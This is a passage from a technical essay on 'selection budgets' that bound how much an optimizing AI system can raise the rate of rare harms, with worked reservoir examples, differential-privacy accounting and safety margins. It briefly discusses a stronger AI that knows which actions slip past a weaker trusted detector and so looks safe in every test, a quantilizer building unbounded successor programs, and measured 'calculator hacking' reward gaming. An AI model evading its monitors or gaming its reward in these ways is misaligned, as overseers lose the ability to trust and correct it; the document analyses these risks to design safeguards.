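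Another commenter replies that Fischer's method would not let the optimizer choose which bit to control. If two satisfactory plans remain in the subset, the optimizer can choose between them but cannot change the database in either. This is correct, but it helps little when p is large. If half of all satisfactory plans use the insecure database, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two remaining plans does. With seven plans left, the chance is over 99%. At a base rate of one half, the formula gives no selection budget for any tolerated rate below 50%, so it would already have ruled out letting the optimizer choose in Gwern's example.

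Fischer answers that ordinary security failures are a separate and easier problem, since the user could keep the optimizer off the internet and carry out the plan on another machine. Gwern doubts that people would take such precautions, given how readily they have connected language models to the internet. Fischer accepts that the method is only for goals that most satisfactory outputs achieve without giving the optimizer more freedom. The method is better suited to guarding against harms that require an unlikely combination of details, such as a hidden backdoor that works only because of an obscure compiler bug. Such backdoors should be very rare among programs that do the same job.

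## When harm depends on several decisions or several stages of selection

A series of decisions can cause harm in combination even if each decision stays within its own safe budget. Taylor illustrates this with two identical games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer that plays each game separately with q = 12.5% always names two numbers above 0.875. Suppose an unknown cost arises only when both numbers are that high. This happens 1 time in 64 under the base distribution, so quantilizing the games separately multiplies the expected cost by 64.

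A quantilizer can instead rank pairs of numbers by their total and pick from the top 12.5% of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. Only one in eight of these pairs has both numbers above 0.875, so the expected harm is 8 times its base level. This method is safer than choosing each number separately, but its average total is lower, about 1.67 compared with 1.875. The average under the base distribution is 1.

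### How the factors multiply

An episode is a sequence of decisions whose effects can combine. Before each decision there is a history, which consists of everything the system has done and observed so far. Suppose that after every history, selection makes no action more than 2^b times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The world's responses to a given action have the same probabilities whoever chose the action, so they cancel, and for T decisions

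Q(episode)/P(episode) ≤ 2^b × 2^b × … × 2^b = 2^(Tb).

Summing over all harmful episodes gives the same limit for the probability of harm. If the decisions use different numbers of bits, the exponent is the total number of bits. Twenty decisions of one bit each therefore allow a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576.

The limit can be exact. Suppose that half of the engineer's nightly plans lower the town's reservoir a little and the other half refill it, and that the town runs out of water only after 20 lowering plans in a row. If the engineer chooses the plans, the chance of this happening in a given run of 20 nights is 1 in 1,048,576. But pumping less saves electricity, so the lowering plans could be exactly the top half of the ranking. A system that uses one bit every night would then always choose a lowering plan, and the town would be certain to run out of water after 20 nights.

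### When the risks only add

The bound is far better if each decision carries only its own risk. Suppose that after every possible history, an action from the base distribution causes harm with probability at most p. With b bits of selection, that probability is at most 2^b p after the same history. The system may reach some histories much more often than the engineer would, but the limit holds after each of them, so it also holds on average over any mixture. By the union bound, the chance of harm in T decisions is at most

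T × 2^b × p.

With 20 decisions of one bit each and p equal to one in a million, this limit is 4 in 100,000. The general rule gives no useful limit here, because it multiplies a base rate of up to 20 in a million by more than a million.

The proof requires the condition to hold after every possible history. In the reservoir example, the engineer's plan for the 20th night empties the reservoir less than once in a million episodes on average, but half the time after 19 lowering plans in a row. The average is low because the engineer almost never creates that history, whereas the selecting system always does. Records of ordinary operation are therefore not enough to establish the condition.

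Testing every history is also infeasible, since even two options a night give over a million possible 20-night episodes. The company could look for a mechanism that stops earlier plans from affecting the risk, such as a valve that refills the reservoir every morning whatever the plan was. Otherwise, it could identify the few quantities through which the past affects the risk, perhaps the water level and the condition of the pipes. It would then measure the harm rate of the engineer's plans at the worst values the system might reach, including values the engineer rarely sees.

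These tests are still needed when the overall result is good. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, points out that a live comparison of actual and estimated harm rates does not limit the error at each prefix (partial episode). The estimate could be far too low after some prefixes and too high after others, with the errors offsetting each other. Selection could then lead the system towards the prefixes where the estimate was too low.

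If the risk each night depends only on the state of the network, the company can compare how often each state occurs. Suppose the reservoir is less than a quarter full on 1 night in 1,000 under the engineer's plans and on 1 night in 50 under the selected plans, a ratio of 20. If no other state has a higher ratio, the expected number of harmful nights is at most 20 times its base level, however many bits each choice used. If the model of the network is small enough, linear programming can find the policy with the best trade-off between the score and this largest ratio. The company would still need a simulation that predicts the states accurately.

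### Harmless decisions that combine

Harm is additive if each decision contributes its own harm and the episode's total is the sum. Taylor shows that b bits of selection per decision then raise the expected total by at most a factor of 2^b, even over many decisions. She also shows that the additivity assumption can fail badly.

In her example, an AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades encode a dangerous AI, this starts it. No single trade does any damage, and any particular sequence of a million trades has a probability of 2^-1,000,000 under the base distribution. Yet a system that always makes the trade needed for that program only doubles the probability of each trade. Someone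 who assumed that harm adds up across trades would conclude that this system is at most twice as harmful as tossing a coin.

Taylor thinks that quantilizing decisions independently is usually not dangerous, and she does not claim that a quantilizer would trade as in the trading example. One that ranks each trade by expected profit would do so only if the profitable trades matched the program. She asks for an assumption about costs that would permit independent quantilizing but rule out the trading example. This assumption would have to restrict costs more than the multiplicative rule, which allows any cost function, but less than additivity.

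Her intuition seems right for harms that need an intricate code, because nothing about an ordinary score would make it favour each piece of the code. It is less convincing for harms that build up from repeating one shortcut, since the score can favour that shortcut every time. In the reservoir example, half of all plans lower the water. If half of the better-scoring plans do too, selection leaves the chance of emptying the reservoir unchanged. If 60% of them do, the chance of 20 lowering plans in a row rises to about 1 in 27,000, which is 38 times the base rate. At 75%, it rises to about 1 in 315. These chances are still far from certainty, but a company would need good evidence about its score before relying on them.

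### Setting and dividing an episode budget

Without such evidence, the company can set a budget for the whole episode. Let p_E be the chance that an episode of unselected decisions causes harm, and τ_E the highest chance it will accept. The bits of the separate decisions must then satisfy

b1 + b2 + … + bT ≤ log2(τ_E/p_E).

If the company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of emptying the reservoir over 20 nights and the base rate is 1 in 1,000,000, the episode budget is 9.97 bits. An equal split gives each night about half a bit, so the system must keep the top 71% of plans.

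The episode has to cover every decision whose effects can combine. If the reservoir keeps falling from one week to the next, treating each week as a separate episode would not help. The company could make weekly episodes legitimate by adding a rule that refills the reservoir every Sunday. Refilling it every morning would remove this harm from the episode budget, leaving the nightly limits for surges and contamination.

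An equal split is rarely the best use of the bits. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, compares a similar budget to money that a designer divides among the parts of a system, judging which parts matter most. Suppose that possible savings range evenly from nothing to £100 on 16 ordinary nights, and from nothing to £800 on four nights of volatile electricity prices. Compared with unselected plans, an equal split saves about £700 more over the 20 nights, while using the whole budget on the four volatile nights, at 2.49 bits each, saves about £1,320 more. When savings are spread evenly like this, a night with twice the range should get one more bit, as long as the budget is large enough to give both nights some bits.

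The system can also decide during the episode how much of the budget to use, for example after seeing tomorrow's electricity prices. The bound still holds if the total stays within the budget on every possible path, not just on average across paths.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies a budget of this kind to copyright. A capable but risky model writes text while staying close to a safer one, and the user sets a single budget, K, for the whole passage. Large differences between the two models help show where the text is likely to be copyrighted, and therefore where the limit matters. The method needs no retraining, and its developers suggest using it wherever a trusted model can restrain a more capable one. The harm bound in this section applies only if such a budget limits the largest probability ratio of the whole passage, not the average.

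An episode budget covers only the choices made under the selection rule. *Embedded Agency* warns that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. If the system writes a program on the third night that controls the pumps from then on, that program could choose among later plans without limit. The company would have to forbid such programs or hold them to the same budget.

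### Choosing among whole plans

The system could instead write complete 20-night plans and choose one. This uses b bits once for the whole episode, and the bound covers every harmful combination of nights. The table compares three rules, assuming each night's savings are independent and uniformly distributed between £0 and £100.

| Rule | Largest factor for any 20-night event | Average extra saving over 20 nights |
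|---|---|---|
| Top half of plans every night | 1,048,576 | £500 |
| Top 71% of plans every night | 1,000 | £292 |
| Top 0.1% of 20-night plans | 1,000 | £425 |

Choosing among whole plans saves more than the nightly rule with the same limit, as Taylor's optimality result suggests. A 20-night plan can have a few expensive nights if the others are cheap enough, whereas the nightly rule rejects the worst plans every night.

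The extra saving requires more work. A system that draws plans until one reaches the top 0.1% needs about 1,000 complete plans on average, covering 20,000 nights of pumping, while the nightly rule needs about 28 nightly plans in total. The company also has to estimate the base harm rate for 20-night plans, which takes longer to observe than the rate for single nights.

A fixed plan cannot respond if a main bursts on the fifth night, so the system can instead choose among policies, which are rules that specify what to do in any situation. Carey treats policies as the actions in tasks with many steps. In his experiments, he scored whole recorded runs, for example by the hopping robot's average forward lean.

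A network trained to copy the best runs chooses one movement at a time, so small copying errors can multiply. If the network makes a certain movement 10% more likely than it should be at each of 100 steps, it could make a particular run almost 14,000 times as likely as it should be, an error of 13.75 bits. Ranking whole runs therefore limits harm over the episode only if the trained network accurately reproduces the distribution of whole runs.

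### Selection inside one decision

A single decision can also pass through several stages of selection. Suppose an operator writes four prompts asking for a pumping plan and keeps the one that tends to produce the cheapest plans. The system uses that prompt to draw four batches of 16 candidates and keeps the best plan from each batch. A manager then chooses among the four finalists.

| Stage | Largest factor | Bits |
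|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 prompts | 4 | 2 |
| Best of 16 samples | 16 | 4 |
| Manager's choice among 4 finalists | 4 | 2 |
| All stages together | 256 | 8 |

The factors multiply for the same reason as in an episode. If one plan in 100,000 would contaminate the water when the operator uses a prompt chosen at random, the probability that the final plan would do so could be up to 0.256%. Counting only the 16 samples would give a maximum of 0.016%. The company's tolerance of 0.1% allows 6.64 bits, so the full process exceeds the budget by 1.36 bits.

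The manager's choice counts toward the selection budget even if the manager means well. A manager who rejects dangerous plans acts as a filter, and the company can measure how much harm this prevents. A manager who just prefers the cheapest finalist adds to the selection. Requests for more finalists also count. With up to three rounds of four finalists, the manager chooses among as many as 12, which uses up to 3.58 bits instead of 2. If the manager can request unlimited rounds, this calculation gives no maximum.

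Choosing a model version is another stage of selection. If developers train eight versions and deploy the one whose plans save the most, they use up to 3 bits relative to picking a version at random. Selection can also be hidden in training. Suppose developers train a model on the best quarter of its own outputs and repeat this five times. Even if each new model copies its training data perfectly, the last could be 1,024 times as likely as the first to produce a particular output, which is 10 bits of selection.

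Selection counts only if the distribution on which the company measured p doesn't already reflect it. If the operator chooses a prompt and the company then measures the harm rate with it, the prompt's 2 bits no longer count. The remaining 6 bits fit the budget if the rate is still 1 in 100,000. The same applies to the choice of a model version, but the company should measure the rate with new tests. If it picked the version for its good result on a particular safety test, that result is likely to be too favourable.

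A choice that the system makes once and uses throughout an episode counts once. If the operator uses 2 bits to choose a prompt and keeps it for 20 nights, and the other stages use b bits a night, the total is 2 + 20b bits. Choosing a new prompt every night would raise the total to 40 + 20b bits.

### What the accounting in differential privacy adds

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. It adds random noise so that changing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. Like a selection budget, the privacy budget ε limits the logarithm of a probability ratio, but it is measured in nats instead of bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

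Separate results can combine here too. Steinke gives the example of an employer who sees how many staff are receiving prenatal care. The total does not identify anyone, but if it rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving that care.

*Composition Basics* (2022), a post drawn from Steinke's chapter, proves that privacy budgets add. The proof multiplies the ratios, as in the bound for episodes. *Lecture 10* (Smith, 2025), a set of course notes, also applies the rule to steps that depend on earlier results, so k steps of ε each have a total budget of at most kε. No smaller total holds for every possible outcome, but the outcomes that reach kε can be very rare. In one of Steinke's examples, the ratio reaches its maximum only if all k random noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2^-k.

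Tighter accounting accepts a small probability δ that the ratio exceeds its limit. For k steps with a budget of ε each, the total becomes

kε²/2 + √(2kε² ln(1/δ)).

If ε_total is this total, the chance of harm after selection is at most e^(ε_total) p_E + δ, so δ counts directly towards the tolerated rate. With δ at 1 in 10,000, a thousand decisions of 0.01 bits each use about 1.4 bits under this formula, compared with 10 under simple addition. For 20 decisions of one bit each, the formula gives about 26 bits, which is worse than the 20 from addition. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) derives exactly how privacy declines over successive queries.

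The formula does not apply to a quantilizer, because it requires a limit on how far selection can lower a probability as well as raise it, and a quantilizer lowers some probabilities to zero. When the kept actions fill the top fraction exactly, their probabilities also all rise by the maximum ratio, so no average cases offset the worst ones. In the reservoir example, each of the 20 choices uses its full bit every time, and accepting a small δ would barely reduce the total.

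Suppose the company wants to limit the chance of a harm over 1,000 nights to 1 in 1,000, the base rate over those nights is one in a million, and savings again range evenly from nothing to £100 a night. With simple addition, a quantilizer must keep the top 99.3% of plans each night, and saves about £340 more over the 1,000 nights than unselected plans would. A gentler rule that takes a plan from the better half 52.1% of the time, instead of 50%, saves about £1,050 more than unselected plans within the same limit on harm. The calculation for the gentler rule sets δ at half of the tolerated rate.

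Rényi divergence budgets also add across decisions. *Optimizing Noise Distributions for Differential Privacy* (Gilani, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) uses this to design noise for a given number of data releases. The Rényi order that gives the tightest privacy guarantee generally falls as the number of releases grows. Noise designed for ten releases gave a total ε of 1.62, compared with 1.74 for the next-best method with the same amount of noise.

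This helps with best-of-n, which seldom reaches its maximum ratio. Best-of-2 can double the probability of an action, so adding up the maximum for each night gives 20 bits over 20 nights. With a base rate of one in a million, that total gives no useful limit on harm. But the Rényi divergence of order 3 is at most half a bit a night, or 10 bits in total, which limits the harm rate to about 1% for the whole episode. In the reservoir example, best-of-2 chooses a lowering plan on 75% of nights and empties the reservoir in about 0.3% of episodes, while picking from the top half every night empties it every time.

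## Safety margins for uncertain inputs and failing assumptions

The water company can only estimate its base harm rate. If the true rate is k times the estimate, a system that uses its full budget can cause harm at k times the tolerated rate. To allow for an error of that size, the company subtracts a safety margin of log2(k) bits from the budget.

Errors of this sort multiply the harm rate, so using fewer bits of selection can always compensate for them. Other errors add a fixed amount to the harm rate, and if that amount is larger than the tolerated rate, reducing selection cannot bring the harm rate down to the tolerated level.

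### What a test without any harm shows

Suppose the company draws 3 million plans from the base distribution, checks them all and finds none that would contaminate the water. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000,000, which falls to 5% when p is about one in a million. At any higher rate, the test would have found a harmful plan more than 95% of the time, so one in a million is the 95% upper bound on p. After n harmless draws, the bound is about 3/n. This matches OpenAI's figure for a test of 100,000 conversations, in which a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of producing at least one event.

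The company could instead calculate the mean of p over all its possible values. This requires a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each value before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and the mean after n harmless draws is 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and the mean after finding K harmful plans among n draws is (K + 1/2)/(n + 1). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use this second formula in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* so that a kind of misbehaviour they never observed still has an estimated rate above zero.

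| Estimate of p after 3 million harmless plans | Value | Budget if τ is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 10^-6 | 6.64 bits |
| Mean under a uniform prior | 3.3 × 10^-7 | 8.23 bits |
| Mean under the Jeffreys prior | 1.7 × 10^-7 | 9.23 bits |

The two means differ by one bit, although they use the same test results. The difference comes entirely from the choice of prior, which the test results cannot determine.

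### Choosing between the mean and the upper bound

If the company fixes b in advance and wants to limit the overall chance of harm, it only needs the mean of p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 or 5 in 10 million, so its mean is 3 in 10 million. With 6 bits, the harm rate is at most 64 times p, which is 6.4 in a million in the first case and 32 in a million in the second. The average of these two limits is 19.2 in a million, which is 64 times the mean of p.

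Setting b after seeing an estimate is riskier. Suppose p is 1 in a million, and the company's tests are equally likely to estimate it at 0.5 or 1.5 in a million. The estimates are right on average, but if the company uses its full budget each time, with τ at 1 in 10,000, the harm rate could be 2 in 10,000 after a low estimate and 0.67 in 10,000 after a high one. The average is 1.33 in 10,000, a third above the tolerance. The company can avoid this problem by using a mean for p that combines a sound prior with all the data used to set b.

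The bias gets worse when a developer compares many systems. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that estimating each candidate's risk and deploying the most aggressive one that looks safe favours candidates whose risk is underestimated. The paper's method includes this choice in the calculation. It starts from a safe policy, whose risk the user already accepts, and an optimized policy that nobody has tested. It caps the ratio of each action's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the capped probabilities to sum to 1.

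To estimate the risk at a given cap, the method weights each recorded action of the safe policy by how much more often the capped policy would choose it. It also adds one imaginary observation with the worst possible outcome. The cap starts at its safest setting and rises until the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance.

The rescaling affects the bit count. If the cap removes 40% of the optimized policy's probability, the rescaling divides what remains by 0.6, so the maximum ratio can exceed the cap by 0.74 bits.

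With no harm among 3 million recorded plans, only the imaginary observation adds to the estimated risk. Its share of the total weight is about 2^b divided by 3 million, which stays below 1 in 10,000 until 2^b reaches about 300. This allows 8.23 bits, the same budget as the mean under a uniform prior. If the records contain harmful plans, the method may allow more selection than the budget formula, because it measures how much the new policy favours those plans instead of assuming the maximum.

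The guarantee has an error term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one recorded observation were different. For small tolerances, this term is almost equal to the average relative change in the cap. To keep the error below a tenth of a 1 in 10,000 tolerance, that change would have to be at most about 1 in 100,000. Prinster and colleagues tested the method at much looser tolerances. In one experiment, a system chose which data to learn from and was allowed to break a constraint 20% of the time. In another, a language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecular design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules, and tolerances above 60% slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer evaluations. These experiments support the method in general but don't show how well it works for very rare harms.

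A regulator may still prefer to set the budget from the upper bound on p. After 3 million harmless draws and under a uniform prior, a budget of 8.23 bits keeps the average harm rate at or below 1 in 10,000. But there is a 37% chance that p is high enough for the limit on harm to exceed the tolerance, and a 5% chance that the limit is more than three times the tolerance. Using the upper bound gives a budget of 6.64 bits, which lowers the chance of exceeding the tolerance to 5% and the average limit to a third of the tolerance.

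The same unknown p also applies to every decision, so bad outcomes cluster. Suppose the company makes 10,000 decisions at an average harm rate of 1 in 10,000. If that rate were known exactly, the chance of five or more contaminations would be about 0.4%. With p as uncertain as it is after the test, the chance is about 3%, although the expected number of contaminations is one in both cases. A regulator who has to answer for a run of accidents probably can't ignore this difference, even though an operator who cares only about the expected number can.

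Meeting a limit with high probability, instead of only on average, reduces usefulness. In a test on medical questions, Prinster and colleagues removed doubtful claims from a model's answers to limit the average share of false ones. A competing method that meets its limit with high probability was more conservative and often kept fewer true claims.

### When an average over situations is enough

Base rates also differ from one situation to another. Let w(x) be the share of nights in situation x, and p(x) the base harm rate on those nights. If the system uses b bits every night, the overall harm rate is at most

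Σ w(x) 2^b p(x) = 2^b p̄,

where p̄ is the average base rate. The company can therefore use the average if it uses the same b everywhere and the mix of situations does not change. As with the storm nights, this limits harm over all nights together but not on each one. Prinster and colleagues say the same of their guarantee, which suits a decision about deploying a policy across a population better than one about a single action. They add that a change in the mix of situations may require a new calibration.

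A company that knows only the average base rate should calculate its risk from the largest number of bits the system uses on any night. Suppose the average is 1 in 100,000, and the system uses 3 bits on nine nights in ten and 8 bits on the tenth, which looks easy. If the base rate is the same every night, harm becomes at most 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 256, or about 33, times as likely. Calculating from the average of 3.5 bits would give a limit of only about 11 times. If all the harmful plans occur on the nights that look easy, the limit is 256 times. This could happen if those nights look easy because the company's simulation leaves out what makes them dangerous.

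An average also misleads when people choose the requests. Suppose one request in a million leads to a harmful plan half the time, and no other request does. The average rate is 1 in 2 million, and a test of 100,000 random requests has a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one. Anyone who finds that request can send it every night, and its p is 50%. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that users may search for such inputs with more resources than the developer's testers had.

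Even users with no bad intentions will eventually send some of the requests most likely to cause harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each query was to produce a bad response in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries grow predictably with the size of the set. They used this to forecast bad behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. For harms too rare to find by ordinary sampling, researchers can also use techniques such as importance sampling and models of a network's internal activity. Whatever the technique, a company that lets anyone use its system needs an upper limit on p for the worst requests it will accept, or a way to refuse them.

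### Errors that multiply the harm rate

The measured rate of harm includes only the harm that someone recognises. If the company's check has a recall of 50%, it catches half of the harmful plans, so the true rate is twice the measured rate and the budget is one bit smaller. At a recall of 10%, the budget is 3.32 bits smaller. The same correction applies when the check finds no harmful plans. Three million plans checked at 50% recall count as only 1.5 million, so the upper bound on p rises to 2 in a million. False alarms have the opposite effect, since they raise the estimate of p and make the budget smaller than necessary, but they add no danger.

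This correction assumes that every kind of harm has some chance of being caught. Alignment Research Center considers a detector built from a weaker but trusted AI system. The detector could have more time than the stronger system, question it about its plan and run separate experiments. If the detector has even a low chance of recognising a catastrophic action, an estimate based on it can still help distinguish a deceptive system from a harmless one. If some actions would always get past the detector and the stronger system knows which ones, it can look safe in every test. Recall on those actions is zero, and no finite number of bits corrects for that. The water company would measure recall on harmful plans it already knows about, so its figure is weak evidence of recall on a kind of harm nobody has thought of.

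The base distribution can also drift after the tests, for example when the supplier updates the model or operators start asking for different plans. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured how much error such changes can introduce into an estimate. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers repeated the measurement on real conversations after the new model's release. Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, or 1 to 2.32 bits.

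The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was much further off. It concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A budget based on the prediction would have been about 4.4 bits too large.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, or 1.3 bits. A company that tests plans on a simulated pipe network may therefore gain more from improving the simulation than from collecting newer requests.

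Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor also worked well, and the simulation did not beat this method overall. The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a company would most need a new estimate when rates change this much. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, too few to measure the size of the errors for a harm that occurs once in 10 million.

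Any uncounted stage of selection also uses up bits of the budget. All these corrections multiply p, so the company can subtract their bits from the budget one after another.

### Errors that add to the harm rate

A multiplicative margin cannot cover harmful plans that the tested distribution never produced, because any multiple of zero is zero. One way to include them is to measure the total variation distance, δ, between the tested and deployed base distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the harm has probability p in the tested distribution, it has probability at most p + δ in the deployed one, and after selection at most

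2^b (p + δ).

If p is one in a million and τ is 1 in 10,000, a δ of one in a million reduces the budget from 6.64 bits to 5.64, and a δ of 1 in 10,000 leaves no budget.

However, δ includes harmless changes. If the engineers start using a new template and 1% of plans now begin at ten o'clock instead of eleven, δ is at least 1%. With 4 bits, the limit on harm would be 16%, even if the new starting time is safe. A limit based on total variation is therefore useful only when the company can show that the two distributions are almost identical, for example because it runs the same model with the same settings on the same kinds of request. Otherwise, it would do better to measure the harm rate again.

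An error made during selection, such as the imperfect copying by Carey's trained quantilizers, raises the limit on the harm rate by less than an equal error in the base distribution. If the actual distribution is within total variation δ of the intended one, Q, the harm rate is at most 2^b p + δ. With 4 bits and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the selection error adds 1 in 100,000 to the limit. An error of the same size in the base distribution would add 16 in 100,000, because selection could multiply it.

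### When the argument itself is wrong

The calculation might also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. In that case, the number of bits in the budget may have little to do with the real risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a published risk estimate gives only the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is

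P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

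For a selection budget, let ε be the chance that the safety argument is wrong and h the chance of harm on a given decision if it is. The harm rate is then at most 2^b p + εh, so

b ≤ log2((τ − εh)/p).

With p at one in a million and τ at 1 in 10,000, an εh of 1 in 20,000 reduces the budget by one bit. If the company knows nothing about h, it has to assume h could be 1, and the term becomes ε. An ε of 1 in 1,000 is then ten times the tolerated rate by itself, so even cutting the budget from 6 bits to 1 would not bring the guaranteed harm rate within the tolerance.

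Ord and colleagues collected some rough evidence on how large ε is likely to be. A statistical model of retractions in biomedical research suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of this evidence comes from safety arguments for AI systems, and many of the errors may have been harmless, so it supports only a loose guess. But an ε far below 1 in 1,000 would need a good explanation.

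Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. A 1999 physics paper used about 30 steps to put the chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It did have a gap, because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but observers could exist only where their planet had survived, whatever the risk. The collider ran for five years before anyone published a correction, although the corrected estimate was still very low.

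Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. The theory behind a selection budget is the proof of the 2^b bound, which is short and easy to check. The model includes the assumptions that harm comes from single decisions and that the company has counted every stage of selection, which are much more likely to fail than the proof. It is also easy to make calculation errors, such as measuring p per tool call and τ per plan.

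Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw could, in general, just as easily mean that the risk is lower than estimated, but when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should assess such risks, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. With τ at 1 in 10,000, a base rate of 10^-40 would allow a budget of about 120 bits. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this estimate is wrong and the base rate is really 1 in 1,000, the mean base rate is one in a million and the budget falls to 6.64 bits.

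A second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything fails together. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that no budget could ever pass because no argument is certain. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Arguments from two teams that rely on the same simulation of the pipes are not independent. The company could also reduce h with a device that works whether or not its calculations are right, such as a sensor that shuts off contaminated water before it reaches any taps. If the sensor works 95% of the time, h is at most 5%, and an ε of 1 in 1,000 adds at most 1 in 20,000.

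Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and assigning a separate team to look for faults. They stress that conservative inputs are not enough, since a cautious value for p does not correct a mistake in the reasoning that uses it.

### A budget with its margins

Suppose the company's best estimate of p is 1 in 10 million, based on its engineers' accident record and an analysis of what could go wrong. With τ at 1 in 10,000, the budget before any margins is 9.97 bits, which would allow best-of-1,000. The company then makes these deductions.

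| Source of error | Factor allowed | Bits deducted | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test of 3 million harmless plans supports only an upper bound of one in a million | 10 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| The check recognises half of the harmful plans | 2 | 1 | 5.64 |
| The base distribution may have drifted since the test | 4 | 2 | 3.64 |

A budget of 3.64 bits corresponds to a factor of 12.5, so the system may choose the best of 12 candidates. The combined margin of 80 raises p to 8 in a million, and choosing the best of 12 then limits the harm rate to 0.96 in 10,000.

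This leaves only 4 in a million for errors that add to the harm rate, which is too little to cover any realistic chance that the argument is wrong. If the company reserves half of τ for that possibility, the budget falls by one more bit, to 2.64 bits, and the system may choose among six candidates. With an ε of 1 in 1,000, the reserve is enough only if h is at most 5%, so the company would need the sensor or something equally reliable.

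The factor-of-four margin for drift in this example is a judgement. It is within the range of errors that Williams and colleagues usually found, but would not have covered their worst case. A company that wanted to cover a 21-fold error would deduct 4.4 bits instead of 2, leaving only 1.25 bits, enough for best-of-2.

### Safety factors and stacked worst cases

Engineers usually express a margin as a safety factor, the ratio between the load a part can bear and the greatest load they expect it to meet. Aircraft structures commonly have a factor of 1.5, which would be 0.58 bits in a selection budget. One reason for the water company's much larger combined factor of 80 is that nobody can measure the rate of a harm that occurs once in 10 million plans as closely as engineers can measure a beam's strength by loading it until it breaks. Doubling a beam's strength also tends to reduce risk more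 than halving the selection factor does. A load of twice the expected maximum is usually much less than half as likely as the maximum itself, while halving the selection factor only halves the limit on harm.

Physical calculations can also be far off when a model leaves something out. Ord and colleagues describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. A safety factor of two applied to the highest prediction would have just covered the error, but the designers could not have known from their model that two was enough.

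Margins can also be too large. Suppose three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of ten. Deducting 3.32 bits for each would use up the example's whole budget of 9.97 bits, but a margin that large is necessary only if all three errors are near their worst at once. Suppose the errors are unrelated, and each is equally likely to raise or lower the harm rate, with a 5% chance of raising it more than tenfold. If the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of about 5.75 bits covers their combined effect 95% of the time and leaves 4.21 bits, or best-of-18. A company that wants to limit only the average harm rate needs a margin of about 4.24 bits and could use best-of-52.

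These smaller margins require evidence that the errors are unrelated. A new kind of request could increase both errors at once by making harmful plans more common and harder for the check to recognise. In that case, the company would be safer adding the full margins. It should also avoid deducting for the same error twice. For example, if it measures p on this month's real requests, it needs no margin for drift that happened before this month.

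When the margins leave no budget, the company can pay for better evidence. Testing 30 million harmless plans instead of 3 million would lower the upper bound tenfold and recover 3.32 bits, although someone would have to check another 27 million plans. Improving the check so that it detects 90% of harmful plans instead of 50% would recover 0.85 bits and might cost much less.

A cautious estimate of p applies to unselected plans too. If that estimate exceeds τ, the company cannot show that even the engineer's own plans are safe enough, though the town may have relied on them for years. The company could then set its tolerance relative to those plans. This needs no margin for p or for the recall of the company's check, since neither affects the ratio. If a language model imitates the engineer, the company would still need a margin for any difference between the model's plans and the engineer's.

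## The calculation applied to measured rates from current AI systems

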